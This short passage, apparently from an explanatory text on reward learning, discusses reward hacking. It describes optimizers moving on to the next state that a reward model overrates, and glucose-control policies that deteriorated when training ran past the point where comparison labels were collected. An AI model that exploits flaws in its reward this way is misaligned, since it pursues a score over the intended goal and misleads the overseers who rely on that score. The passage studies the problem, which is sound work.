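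Finally, once one exploit is corrected, the optimizer moves to the next most overrated state. Even if a person approves everything that ReQueST's search found, a stronger optimizer may still find other states that the reward model overrates. The glucose policies deteriorated only after training continued well past the point where the researchers had stopped collecting comparisons. If engineers optimize harder or longer than they did while collecting labels, they need to label the new behavior too.
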